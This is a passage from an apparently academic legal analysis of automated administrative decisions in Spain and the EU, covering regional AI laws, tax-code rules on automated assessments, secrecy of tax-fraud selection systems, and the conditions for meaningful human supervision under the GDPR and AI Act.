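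None of this binds an authority. According to its preamble, the Charter "no tiene carácter normativo" (has no normative character), and no official gazette published it. Luis could not have a refusal annulled just by citing section XVIII. Even a binding version would allow wide exceptions, because the wording lets norms other than statutes lift the reserve. Ponce Solé therefore wants the legislature to add a limit to Article 41. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap, because it does not distinguish between regulated and discretionary powers.

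Some regions have binding rules of their own:

| Region | Rule |
|---|---|
| Catalonia, Law 26/2010 | Authorities may automate only acts that a program can adopt using objective criteria and parameters. |
| Extremadura, Decree-law 2/2023 | The regional administration may adopt administrative acts through AI systems. |
| Valencian Community, Law 6/2024 and Decree 54/2025 | Authorities must assess AI systems before using them; there is a public register of algorithms. |
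| Galicia, Law 2/2025 | Automation is limited to decisions without subjective or legal assessment; most others require a person. |

Extremadura's *Decreto-ley 2/2023, de 8 de marzo* (BOE, 2023) sets out urgent measures to promote AI, and the sentence Huergo Lora quotes from it contains no exception for discretion. The Valencian rules focus on risk and publicity and restate the GDPR right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Basque Country has a public register of algorithmic systems, and Asturias adopted a decree on the administration's use of AI in July 2025.

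The Catalan and Galician limits would exclude different decisions, although they look similar. Once somebody has written the points table for the emergency fund, its parameters are objective, so the program could arguably pass the Catalan test even though the programmer now makes the choice. The Galician rule depends on the assessment that a decision involves, so it would probably exclude the fund. It may also exclude some regulated decisions. For example, whether Ana's brother belongs to her household is a legal question with only one correct answer, but answering it requires legal assessment.

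The Galician legislature was not hostile to the technology. The preamble to BOE's *Ley 2/2025, de 2 de abril* (2025) describes intelligent technologies as more transformative than any earlier advance. The consolidated text, lex.gal's *Lei 2/2025, do 2 de abril* (2025), shows that another law amended seven of the law's articles in December 2025, so authorities need to check the current wording before relying on summaries of the original.

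These laws probably change little in practice. The Constitution gives the State exclusive power over the basic rules for public administrations, which limits what a region can add. Huergo Lora describes most regional provisions as statements of policy and expects courts would almost never annul a decision for breaching them.

### Automatic awards and human refusals

The work can also be divided by outcome, as Tahirí Moreno does by presuming that unfavourable results may be wrong. In his example of a subsidy with 1,000 applications, the computer program grants 900 immediately and officials examine only the other 100. He argues that checking every application would bring back full human intervention and make the automation pointless.

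He limits the proposal to regulated powers. It works well for Ana's monthly allowance because paying her takes nothing from another family. A mistaken award costs public money but doesn't deprive any eligible applicant of the benefit.

Suppose instead that the subsidy has money for only 200 of the 1,000 applicants, and goes to those with the most points under a published scale. The power is still regulated. A fault in the program gives 30 households ten points too many and moves them into the top 200, which pushes 30 other households out. Under the presumption, the 200 awards take effect at once and officials check the 800 refusals. The 30 displaced households have the correct number of points, which is below the cut-off on the list. An official who checks their files one by one will find nothing wrong, because the mistakes are in the winners' files, which nobody has checked.

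If someone discovers the fault later, the money may already be gone. Tahirí Moreno describes the automatic approvals as provisional, but a household that has spent its grant on a new roof cannot easily return it. For competitive grants, the authority should therefore hold back every award until people have checked the ranking. They need to look for winners among the 200 who received too many points and unsuccessful applicants who received too few, starting with those near the cut-off.

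The same difficulty arises when a decision affects a third party. A licence that lets a bar stay open until three in the morning is favourable to the owner but unfavourable to the family upstairs. Almost every award from a discretionary fund also disadvantages someone else, since money spent on Ana's boiler is not available for Luis's rent. Whether a decision is favourable to the applicant is a safe test only when granting the application leaves everybody else's position unchanged.

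### A reserve that a signature can satisfy

Berning Prieto thinks that a general ban on automated discretion would sacrifice speed and objectivity. He suggests letting AI systems make discretionary decisions, with a final human check where considerations such as good faith or equity matter. However, files are not marked in advance as raising these considerations. If the system selects which files to check, a person may never see the unusual case that most needs attention. If a person checks every file, the effectiveness of this supervision depends on what the check involves.

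Berning Prieto quotes two administrative lawyers. Julián Valero Torrijos, much like Tahirí Moreno, thinks an office-holder who signs the product of an automated process validates it only formally. Isaac Martín Delgado thinks the act still belongs to the competent body. Both can be right, because a body can be responsible for a decision even if nobody exercised the discretion.

An official's signature gives Luis some protection, because he knows which body to appeal against and the official may have to answer for serious negligence. But it does not give him the individual weighing that Ponce Solé's reserve is meant to secure. It also does not prevent the displacement that Huergo Lora describes. If the head of the office signs every result from the points table, the programmer's preference for a second child over an eviction still decides the cases, as it would without her signature.

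Language models make it harder to tell when an official has signed a decision without reading it. An unread refusal used to look like a form letter, but a model can now write 300 different refusals, each mentioning the applicant's children, debts and arguments. Ponce Solé allows AI to support every discretionary decision, so a ban on *full* automation would not cover these letters as long as someone had signed them. Tahirí Moreno would exclude opaque systems from discretionary decisions about people's rights, even as support, partly because officials easily trust systems that seem objective. That would also deprive officials of useful information, such as a forecast of which families are likely to lose their homes. A narrower rule would let the office use the forecast but require the official to decide whether Luis's eviction should come before Ana's boiler and record the reasons.

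## Decision support and automated decisions in the Spanish tax code

Tax officials have much less choice than the managers of an emergency fund, because the tax due follows from the facts and the statute. They also handle millions of returns a year, so they had good reason to automate early. The General Tax Law (Law 58/2003; consolidated text, Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2003) had rules on automated action before the general administrative legislation did.

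### Who answers for the program

Article 96 requires the tax authority to promote the use of electronic means, within the limits of the Constitution and the laws. When the authority acts automatically, taxpayers must be able to identify the bodies that program and supervise the system and the bodies that decide appeals. The authority must also approve in advance the programs it uses to exercise its powers, in a form to be set by regulation.

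That regulation is Royal Decree 1065/2007, in the text published by Boletín Oficial del Estado (2007). Article 84 requires the authority to first name much the same bodies as the general rule, Article 41 of Law 40/2015, including the body responsible for the result if someone appeals. Unlike the general rule, the decree does not mention an audit of the system or its source code.

Article 85 of the decree is stricter than the general rule in one respect, because the body that answers on appeal must itself approve the application by resolution. This makes it hard for that body to blame its IT department for the program's errors. Taxpayers can consult the list of approved applications on the authority's website. The Madrid university UC3M lists two resolutions, of 29 December 2010 and 21 March 2013, by which the Tax Agency's directorate approved applications for automated action.

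The decree requires approval for fewer programs than the statute seems to. Article 96 of the statute covers any program that the authority uses to exercise its powers, whereas Article 85 of the decree covers only automated action in which the program directly determines the content of an act. Suppose the agency has one program that issues certificates and another that scores taxpayers for inspection. The decree requires approval only for the first, but the wording of the statute requires it for both, because choosing whom to inspect is also an exercise of power.

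The narrower rule has a practical reason, since no authority could pass a resolution for every spreadsheet. But under Article 96, the regulation can set only how programs are approved, not which programs need approval. There is therefore a good argument that a scoring system needs approval even if an official takes every decision.

### When a reply counts as a decision

Under Article 100(2), an automated reply from the tax authority "tendrá la consideración de resolución" (shall be regarded as a decision) in procedures that provide for this kind of ending. Díaz Calvarro, in *Decisional Computing in the Tax Administration*, treats such replies as going beyond the use of computers for taxpayer services and help programs.

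The words "regarded as" can be read in two ways. On one reading, the reply is not a true decision, because no official has formed a view of the case, and the law only gives it the effects of a decision. On the other, it is an ordinary decision, and the phrase only makes that clear. Article 96 supports the second reading because it treats automated action as an exercise of the authority's own powers that can be appealed.

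The choice between these readings makes little difference to a taxpayer who receives an automated reply. The reply ends the procedure either way, and under Article 103 the authority must give reasons if it assesses tax, imposes an obligation or refuses a tax benefit. The readings differ on how far the authority may automate. If the law only creates a fiction, the authority should use it only where a procedure expressly provides for it. Article 133 does not include an automated reply among the five ways to end a "data verification", the simplest kind of tax check.

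The Ministerio de Hacienda bases automated tax action on Articles 96 and 100 together, along with Article 84 of the decree. On that broader basis, a system could arguably issue the assessment that ends a data verification. This is the better reading of automated action in general, but it leaves the restriction in Article 100 with very little effect. An authority that wants to avoid this dispute should make sure the rules of each procedure expressly allow a system to end it.

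The law treats some automated outputs as information rather than decisions. For example, the decree allows systems to issue certificates to other public bodies stating whether a business is up to date with its taxes. Because such a certificate counts as information, the business can't appeal against it. The business has ten days to object, and the issuing body then has ten days to correct the certificate or explain why it will not. A wrong certificate can still lead to the business being refused a grant, but the business can dispute the error again when it appeals against the refusal.

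### One discrepancy, from data matching to appeal

Marta lets a flat through an online platform and declares €6,000 in rent. The platform reported €9,000 to the Tax Agency because its software counted a €3,000 booking that the guest had cancelled and the platform had refunded. At an assumed tax rate of 30 per cent, and ignoring her expenses, the difference comes to €900 in tax. The table shows what a system can do at each step and who supervises it.

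| Step | Support or decision? | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Data matching | Support: the program finds a difference | The agency's tax and IT departments; nobody need look at the individual match |
| Risk selection | Support in law, but it can settle who receives a letter | The agency itself, under a confidential plan |
| Proposed assessment | Support if an official adopts the draft; an automated step if the system sends it | The official, or the bodies named under Article 84 |
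| Allegations | Support: a program may sort or summarise replies | The official who weighs the evidence |
| Assessment | Support if an official really considers it; a decision if the system issues it | The official, or the bodies named under Article 84 |
| Penalty | Support: a program can calculate the amount | The official who judges whether the taxpayer was at fault |
| Appeal | Support at most | The office that decided, a review tribunal or a court |

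The matching program works correctly in this case. It compares two figures and detects a discrepancy, which is one of the grounds in Article 131 for opening a data verification. The mistake is in the platform's data, so testing the program would not reveal it.

The agency can also use such data earlier, to prepare a draft return for the taxpayer. If Marta had confirmed a draft that showed €9,000, the figure would have become her own statement. Under Article 108(4), such statements are presumed true for the taxpayer, who can correct them only with evidence. The draft does not bind the agency, which may still check her figures later.

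The agency then selects which differences to pursue, because it can't pursue them all. It might use a simple rule that picks the largest amounts, or a statistical model that ranks taxpayers by the chance that they owe money. The method doesn't change what Marta owes, but it determines whether anyone asks her about the €3,000. Article 99(4) lets her obtain copies of the documents in her file, but these need not include a ranking that the agency produced before the file existed.

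If the agency believes its data are sufficient, its first letter to Marta can already be a proposed assessment. Under Article 132, the agency must briefly state the facts and legal grounds behind the proposal. If it writes that she declared €6,000 and the platform reported €9,000, that is enough for her to find the cancelled booking without knowing how the agency selected her.

She then has 10 to 15 days to submit her allegations, meaning her arguments and evidence. The agency may presume that third-party information is true, but Article 108(4) requires it to check the information if she says it is wrong. The agency can ask the platform to confirm and prove the figure. This duty to check is probably the most valuable safeguard in the procedure, because it stops the agency from simply citing the €9,000 in its database.

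It works only for people who object. Suppose the same fault in the platform's software affects 2,000 owners by the same amount, and 600 of them send proof of the refund. The agency corrects those 600 cases and charges the other 1,400 a total of €1.26 million on income they never received. An official who reads one reply sees only one cancelled booking, but the department that supervises the matching program could find the pattern by counting successful objections for each platform.

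The assessment (*liquidación*) is the act by which the competent body calculates the debt. It must give reasons if it departs from Marta's figures. But Articles 131 to 133 don't require a named official to have considered her reply, or specify what that official must record. If the system sends the proposal, receives no reply for two weeks and then sends the assessment, nobody has looked at the case. Article 22 of the GDPR requires a law with suitable safeguards for such a decision. The tax code lets Marta give her view and appeal, but these articles do not expressly guarantee that a person will intervene.

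The rules for tax inspections are more demanding. Inspectors must normally hold a hearing before they draw up their report. An official signs the report, which must contain that official's name and a legal assessment of the taxpayer's arguments. If the taxpayer disagrees with the report, this assessment may go in a separate document. The law therefore guarantees much more human work in inspections than in the small, numerous cases where programs can do most of it.

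A penalty requires a further judgement, because the General Tax Law punishes only conduct that is at least negligent. If Marta had really left out €3,000, the basic fine would be 50 per cent of the unpaid tax, or €450 before any reductions. A program can calculate that fine, but it can't infer negligence from the unpaid amount alone, and Spanish courts have annulled penalties that relied on that inference. An official has to ask whether she hid the rent, misread a rule or relied on a wrong statement from the platform.

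Marta can ask the office that issued the assessment to reconsider it, or go to an economic-administrative tribunal, which belongs to the Finance Ministry but works separately from the offices that apply taxes. After that, she can go to court. In each case she can win by proving the refund, without any information about the matching program. An owner who suspects that the agency selects foreigners more often than Spaniards is in a much weaker position, because a correct assessment contains no evidence of how the agency chose its targets.

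### What the Tax Agency promises

In its *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial*, dated 1 December 2025, Spain's Tax Agency (Agencia Tributaria) promises that its automated actions will never be based solely on the output of an AI system. It says that people will always supervise the decisions a system proposes, "validándolas o modificándolas" (validating or modifying them).

This mixes two legal categories. An action that an employee has validated is not automated under Article 41, at least if validating counts as direct intervention. In substance, the agency is making a serious commitment not to let AI issue decisions on its own. But it does not explain what an official must do to validate a proposal, how much time the official should have, or whether the file should record the changes, so an official could approve each proposal after a few seconds and claim to have kept the promise.

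The agency's promise that a person will check proposals also covers only AI, such as statistical models. The strategy excludes mass data processing, network analysis, risk analysis and robotic automation when these systems follow fixed rules written by people. The program that compared Marta's €6,000 with the platform's €9,000 would be excluded, so nothing in this document promises that a person will check its proposals, although Marta's case shows that they can be wrong.

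The strategy uses "human in the loop" mainly to mean supervision of the system as a whole. People are to take part in collecting the data, checking their quality, choosing the technique, training the system and monitoring its results. The tax departments define what a system should do, and the IT department builds and monitors it. The agency's internal audit service and a committee on IT security and control also carry out checks. This arrangement is better than the seafarers' scheme, in which one department writes and audits the code, but the audit service is still part of the agency.

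The agency has sensible reasons for wanting AI. A well-designed system can treat equal cases equally, and analysis of past decisions can expose unnoticed bias. The agency also hopes to help taxpayers correct mistakes as they file. If the online form had warned Marta about the €9,000, she could have explained the refund before anyone opened a procedure. When the system supports the taxpayer in this way, a false alarm takes a few minutes of her time instead of costing her €900.

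The strategy does not name any AI system that the agency uses. Spanish writing on tax law has mentioned internal tools such as Zújar, which searches and cross-references taxpayers' data, and Hermes, which analyses risk. AEDAF's *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026), a set of proposed amendments from the Spanish association of tax advisers, refers more generally to data mining, risk scoring and the collection of information from social networks and platforms. None of these sources shows which tools learn from data and which apply written rules.

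Outsiders therefore can't verify whether a model ranked Marta, how many of its flags are correct, or how often officials change its proposals. The Agencia Tributaria says it will tell people when they interact directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it makes no similar promise to people whom a system selects for a check. It offers transparency only as far as technical feasibility and the confidentiality of tax data allow.

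### Tax authorities under the AI Act

The AI Act does little to fill this gap. It classifies various law enforcement systems as high-risk, which makes them subject to duties on documentation, accuracy and human oversight. According to recital 59, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A model that selects Marta for a tax check is therefore outside that category, even though it is meant to find people who may have broken the law.

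The recital concerns administrative proceedings, so it does not cover a system intended for investigating tax crimes or smuggling. It also does not rule out the Act's other high-risk categories. If a tax authority used AI to decide who may receive an essential family benefit, for example, the category for public assistance benefits could apply.

The distinction makes some sense because the police can arrest a suspect, while a tax check usually leads to a letter and a bill. But an administrative tax penalty can be heavy, and people wrongly selected by a model face the same worry and paperwork under either label. For most tax models, the main legal limits are still the GDPR, procedural rules and the agency's own promises.

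### Confidential plans and the 2026 bill

Article 116 of the General Tax Law requires the tax authority to draw up an annual control plan. The plan is confidential, but the authority may publish the general criteria behind it. For example, it can announce that it will look closely at holiday lets, without revealing how large a discrepancy triggers a letter.

A Spanish government bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), would extend this confidentiality. Parliament published it in its gazette on 12 June 2026, as number 97-1. An article from November 2026 states that the bill lapsed with the general election. Neither the lapse nor any later revival is confirmed, but under the chamber's rules, unfinished bills lapse when parliament dissolves. The bill's clauses are best read as proposals.

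The bill would extend Article 116 to cover selection systems and any automated, algorithmic, analytical or AI system for preventing and controlling tax fraud. These systems would be confidential to the extent that knowledge of them could make tax enforcement less effective or evasion easier. The authority could not disclose the protected information to the public, to taxpayers or to "órganos ajenos a la aplicación de los tributos" (bodies outside the application of taxes). It could still publish general or aggregate information that did not put enforcement at risk.

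Under Article 170 of the 2007 decree, inspection plans and the systems for selecting people to inspect are already confidential, and the wording is very similar to the bill's. The bill would raise that rule from a decree to a statute and extend it from inspections to all work against tax fraud. If the bill has lapsed, the decree's narrower secrecy rule still applies.

The higher rank would matter in a dispute like the BOSCO case, where the Supreme Court weighed access to the source code against the risks of disclosure. Special rules on access in other legislation take precedence over the transparency statute, so a secrecy clause in the tax code would probably displace much of that balancing.

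### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is easy to justify. Suppose the agency ignores differences below €500 because pursuing them costs more than the tax recovered. If it published the threshold, 200,000 landlords could each leave out €499 with very little risk. If they all did, at a tax rate of 30 per cent, the treasury would lose almost €30 million a year, in effect at the expense of taxpayers who declared honestly.

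Statistical models have a similar weakness. If a model has learned that restaurants with few card payments often hide income, a dishonest owner who knows this can put more sales through the card machine and hide income elsewhere. The model then becomes less accurate. Keeping its factors and weights secret may preserve its value until the agency retrains it.

This argument applies to thresholds, weights and any detail from which people could work them out, but not to the existence of a system. Knowing that the agency uses a program called Hermes for risk analysis does not help a landlord hide €499. Nor would it help to know which office runs the program, when it was last audited or, in most cases, what overall share of its flags prove correct.

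AEDAF accepts that the agency needs secrecy to fight fraud. Its amendments would keep confidential the parts of the code, data and weights whose disclosure would directly harm that work, but the agency would have to justify this in a public report on each system. When full disclosure was impossible, the agency would still have to give an affected taxpayer a meaningful account of the system's logic, the main types of data it used and its role in the result. This account would need careful drafting, because a very precise explanation to one taxpayer could reveal a threshold to everybody.

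### Who could look behind the secrecy

AEDAF's most serious objection is that the phrase "bodies outside the application of taxes" could allow selection systems to be withheld from judges, the economic-administrative tribunals, the data protection authority, the Transparency Council and Spain's AI supervision agency. Taxpayers would then have no effective way to challenge discriminatory selection, because no independent body could examine it.

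This reading goes too far when applied to the courts. The Constitution charges them with reviewing whether the administration acts lawfully, and a judge would probably interpret an ordinary statute consistently with that. Spanish legislation also cannot simply remove the investigative powers that the GDPR gives to data protection authorities. The economic-administrative tribunals are more exposed to this reading, because the General Tax Law separates their work from the application of taxes. The Transparency Council is also plainly an outside body. A sentence stating that the secrecy does not apply to courts and supervisors would settle the matter, and AEDAF proposes one, with confidential access where necessary.

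AEDAF also objects that the agency would judge for itself when disclosure might harm its work. The phrase "in so far as" limits the secrecy, but the limit means little if no outsider can see enough to check whether the agency keeps to it. The duty to justify secrecy for each system would help, since a court could at least ask why publishing an error rate would assist fraud.

AEDAF also complains that the government added the clause too late for the advisory bodies to assess it. It quotes warnings from the Council of State, the judiciary's governing council and the State's lawyers, but acknowledges that none of them assessed the clause directly. Their warnings therefore support AEDAF's general position on opacity more than its reading of the clause's wording. AEDAF also argues that a limit on fundamental rights needs an organic law, which requires an absolute majority in the Congress. The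 bill is called an organic law, but it gives that rank to only a few of its provisions, and the secrecy clause is not among them.

### "Mere support" and the public inventory

Article 12 of the bill would create an inventory of AI systems in the state's public sector, but not those of regional governments or town councils. Each entry would have to name at least the supplier, the body using the system and the system's category. The bill does not require an entry to include a system's purpose, error rate or arrangements for human supervision, although a later regulation could require more information.

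The inventory would cover AI systems that "intervengan en los procedimientos administrativos electrónicos" (take part in electronic administrative procedures). According to AEDAF, the agency could keep a system out of the inventory by saying that a selection model works before any procedure begins, or that a program that drafts assessments is "mere support" because an official signs the result.

The first way around the rule is more convincing, because selection normally takes place before the agency opens a procedure, as in Marta's case. The second is less clear, because the text contains no exception for support tools. A program that drafts an assessment takes part in the procedure in any ordinary sense, whoever signs the assessment. AEDAF is predicting how the agency would interpret the rule. The prediction is reasonable, since public bodies often describe their tools as support, but a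 court could reject that interpretation.

Article 12 also makes express exceptions for defence, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems still under development, and information that the transparency statute allows an authority to withhold. A further exception covers systems that protect benefits and contributions or detect fraud. Under a separate rule for tax fraud, information would enter the inventory "en su caso" (where applicable), and no entry could allow anyone to "conocer, reproducir, inferir o eludir" (know, reproduce, infer or evade) the system.

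AEDAF objects particularly to the word "know", which, read literally, could prevent the agency from publishing even a system's name. AEDAF also points out that special rules for registering tax-fraud systems make no sense if the opening paragraph already excludes those systems because they work outside a procedure. This is a good criticism of the drafting, but it also gives a court a reason to read the opening paragraph broadly enough for the special rules to have an effect.

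To close these gaps, AEDAF would include in the inventory any system whose score, alert or draft has a relevant influence on the opening, priority, reasoning or outcome of a case, even if a human later signs the decision. This test is close to the one in SCHUFA, which depended on how strongly the bank relied on the score, but it would require less influence. The lower threshold seems appropriate for an inventory, because an entry informs the public and does not prohibit anything.

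AEDAF cites French law as a model. In France, a decision based on algorithmic processing must be identified as such, and the person affected can ask how far the processing contributed to the result, which data it used and how it weighted them. The comparison is useful for ordinary benefits and assessments, but weaker for selecting cases to check for fraud, because the French rule has an exception for detecting and preventing offences.

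The bill would require every state entity to appoint an "AI delegate", who would be partly responsible for supervision within it. AEDAF notes that nothing in the text would stop the Tax Agency from choosing the head of its IT department, who would then review systems that the department had built. It wants the delegate to be protected against instructions and dismissal, as data protection officers already are. Under the bill, a public body that broke the AI Act would receive a formal reprimand and orders to correct the problem, while a company could be fined.

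AEDAF's most useful amendment for an individual taxpayer concerns the case file. Whenever a system contributed to an action, the file would have to record the system's name and version, the unit responsible, the date, the output and what the official did with it. If the system had a material influence and the record was missing, the action would lack sufficient reasons. An inventory would reveal that the agency has a ranking system, but Marta would need this record to learn that it had ranked her. A dishonest landlord would also learn more, because his file would contain the output, such as a risk score. The agency would have to tell him which factors had determined it, even if it could keep the exact weights secret.

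## The conditions for meaningful supervision

An official who supervises a system's decisions must be able to change an output and must actually consider whether to do so. Regulators and researchers describe what this requires in different terms, but most of their requirements fit six conditions: authority to depart from the output, competence, access to the facts, time, independence from pressure to agree, and an actual judgement before the decision takes effect. An official can meet five of these and still have no real influence on the case.

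### Six conditions, each missing in turn

Suppose Elena works in Ana's provincial office. The program has multiplied Ana's monthly wage by 14 and proposes a refusal. Elena opens the payslips, finds an income of €12,600 and knows that Ana qualifies, but her screen has only a "continue" button and a comment box. Elena lacks authority because she cannot change the result. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) gives the example of a prison officer who cannot change a prediction of reoffending or the judge's decision based on it.

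Expert committees can be just as powerless. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions. A later EDPS self-assessment tool, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), includes a question on whether the official's task description expressly mentions the power to override.

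Competence requires understanding both the subject matter and the limits of the system. Suppose Elena has full authority, the complete file and enough time, but believes the fraud model is almost always right, even though only about one flag in four was correct in the earlier example. She will probably read an unexplained deposit as confirming the fraud she already assumes. A data scientist who knew the error rates might not know when a brother who sleeps on the sofa counts as a member of the household.

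Police in the Basque Country have used a scale called EPV-R since 2010 to estimate the risk of serious violence by a partner, and the courts later began using it too. The EDPS reports that police officers and judges often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and that some followed them uncritically.

Even if Elena understands the model perfectly, she may not have enough information about the case. Suppose her screen shows two cash deposits and a score, but Ana's letter explaining that she sold her car is in another department's archive. Elena could set the flag aside but sees no reason to. The AEPD expects the official to have access to the data behind an output, information on how the authority collected it, and relevant context that the system did not consider. Dutch guidance of July 2025 similarly requires assessors to look beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy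 Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In practice, Elena must be able to ask Ana about the deposits and wait for her answer.

An explanation of how the model reached its score cannot replace those facts. The EDPS warns that such explanations mainly clarify routine cases and may not reveal when the system cannot handle a case.

Time is the easiest condition to measure. An official with 40 files and a seven-hour day has 10.5 minutes for each file. That is enough to compare payslips with a rule, but probably not to read three months of bank statements. When a few files are difficult, most get less time than the average. If four need 45 minutes each, the other 36 get less than seven minutes each. The AEPD gives the example of an official who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute for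 eight hours.

In its checklist, the EDPS suggests limiting the number of files per shift and assigning no other duties during supervision. If Elena also spent two hours a day answering the telephone, her time per file would fall from 10.5 minutes to 7.5. Offices more often set production targets, which fix a minimum number of files instead of a maximum.

Now suppose Elena has enough time, but her temporary contract is about to expire and her manager ranks staff by how often they agree with the program. She lacks independence. Something similar happened in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the resulting debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices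 over their accuracy.

Pressure can also be less direct, and the AEPD mentions limits on how many results an official may dispute and reluctance to question a system the organisation has invested in. Elena can be independent in this sense and still answer to her superior, who can tell her how to interpret "household". She still has to apply that interpretation to Ana's brother. But an instruction to accept whatever the program proposes leaves nobody to judge the case.

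Even with all of this in place, Elena may click "approve all" on a Friday afternoon without judging the cases, or she may judge them too late. Suppose the system stops Ana's payments on Monday, and Elena studies the flag carefully and restores them on Thursday. By then Ana has missed her rent, although no person decided to stop her payments. In the Uber case, the deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority said that such decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). If an authority wants payments to stop while a flag awaits review, a person should make that decision too, unless a law allows the system to make it.

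Several conditions often fail together. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the classification, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, too little training and unclear instructions about when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. More training would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

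### Where the lists differ

UK law now expressly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, set out five criteria for such involvement in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026).

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from the purpose of supervision, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce risk if some available action would avert the harm (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they can choose the action and carry it out (self-control), and they want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

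| Condition | AEPD | EDPS report | ICO draft | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, under the name "competence" | Yes | Yes | Causal power |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supports the four conditions but is not one of them |
| Access to facts | Includes context the system ignored | Information needed to evaluate the output | Data and factors behind the decision | Epistemic access |
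| Time | Yes, for each decision | Yes | Not listed separately | Time pressure weakens the other conditions |
| Independence | Yes, with diligence | Yes, with fitting intentions | Not listed separately | Partly, through fitting intentions |
| Judgement before effect | Yes | Main focus, although sampling may follow later | Yes, in every decision | Later correction can also count |

The AEPD and the EU guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR use "competence" differently. The AEPD uses it for the legal power to change an outcome, as Spanish administrative lawyers do, and treats knowledge separately as training. Under the EU guidelines, a reviewer needs "authority and competence", where competence means ability. A public body that reads the Spanish list quickly could think it had met both requirements by appointing an official with that legal power.

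The AEPD asks for more than the ICO on access to facts. In its draft, the ICO tells the official to consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". Elena would satisfy a literal reading of this by checking that the two deposits were real, without finding out about the car. The AEPD's wording is better for statistical systems, because the most useful thing an official can add is often a fact the model had no field for.

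Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control concerns the supervisor's state of mind. Someone who is exhausted, or whose work is so dull that their attention inevitably wanders, may have an override button and still be unable to use it purposefully. The EDPS restates the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as being able to override the system when appropriate. This largely repeats the first condition and omits attention, although the EDPS discusses cognitive load and vigilance elsewhere in the report. An authority can influence attention through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links attention to stimulating work and autonomy.

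Supervisors need fitting intentions as well as independence, because an official under no pressure might still use overrides to refuse applicants with foreign surnames. Sterz and colleagues warn of a conflict of roles when the person who supervises a system also uses it to make their own decisions. This is the normal arrangement in public administration, where the official who checks the proposal usually decides the case as well. Elena may want to protect Ana from the program's mistakes and also to clear her desk by Friday, so there is good reason for somebody else to check how well she supervises.

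The largest difference is that Sterz and colleagues describe a supervisor who is capable and willing, while the ICO asks whether a person was meaningfully involved in each decision. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The ICO says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough because some decisions will escape them. The ICO's approach is the right one for deciding whether Ana's refusal was solely automated, because it does not help Ana that Elena studied the next file. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are more useful when the authority is designing the supervisor's job.

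Under the ICO's draft, a system also makes no decision when it automatically applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as a business's rule to accept only certain payment cards. A broad reading would put the faulty multiplication by 14 outside the British test, although the ICO lists the refusal of a benefit among decisions with legal effects. Under the EU's GDPR, the same program can count as making a decision.

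Of these lists, only the statutory test in the UK is binding. In a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Suppliers and authorities under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for supervision between the provider, which develops a high-risk system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Ana's regional government would be the deployer of a fraud model that it bought from a software company.

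Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
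- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. This rule does not apply to a benefits model. Its supplier could comply with Article 14 by providing good information and a working override function, even if no official ever used the override.

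Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that the system is being used. This would help someone like Luis, whose refusal was signed by an official.

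Article 26 does not list time among its requirements for human supervision, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regional government could give a trained official full authority and 400 files to finish in four hours, and argue that it had complied. The best reply is that an official with 36 seconds per file lacks the "necessary support" that the article requires. That interpretation is reasonable, but an express limit on workload would be clearer.

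Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. Its example is very similar to Ana's case: a system proposes how much aid to pay to families without resources. The guide distinguishes "human in the loop", where a person validates each action before it takes effect, from "human on the loop", where a person can reverse it afterwards. It generally recommends human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many files. In the example, the public manager can analyse the applications one by one and must validate the proposed amount. This is more than Article 14 expressly requires, and much closer to the ICO's test.

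### Preparatory tasks and profiling

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses outside regulated products, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential public assistance. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems intended to:

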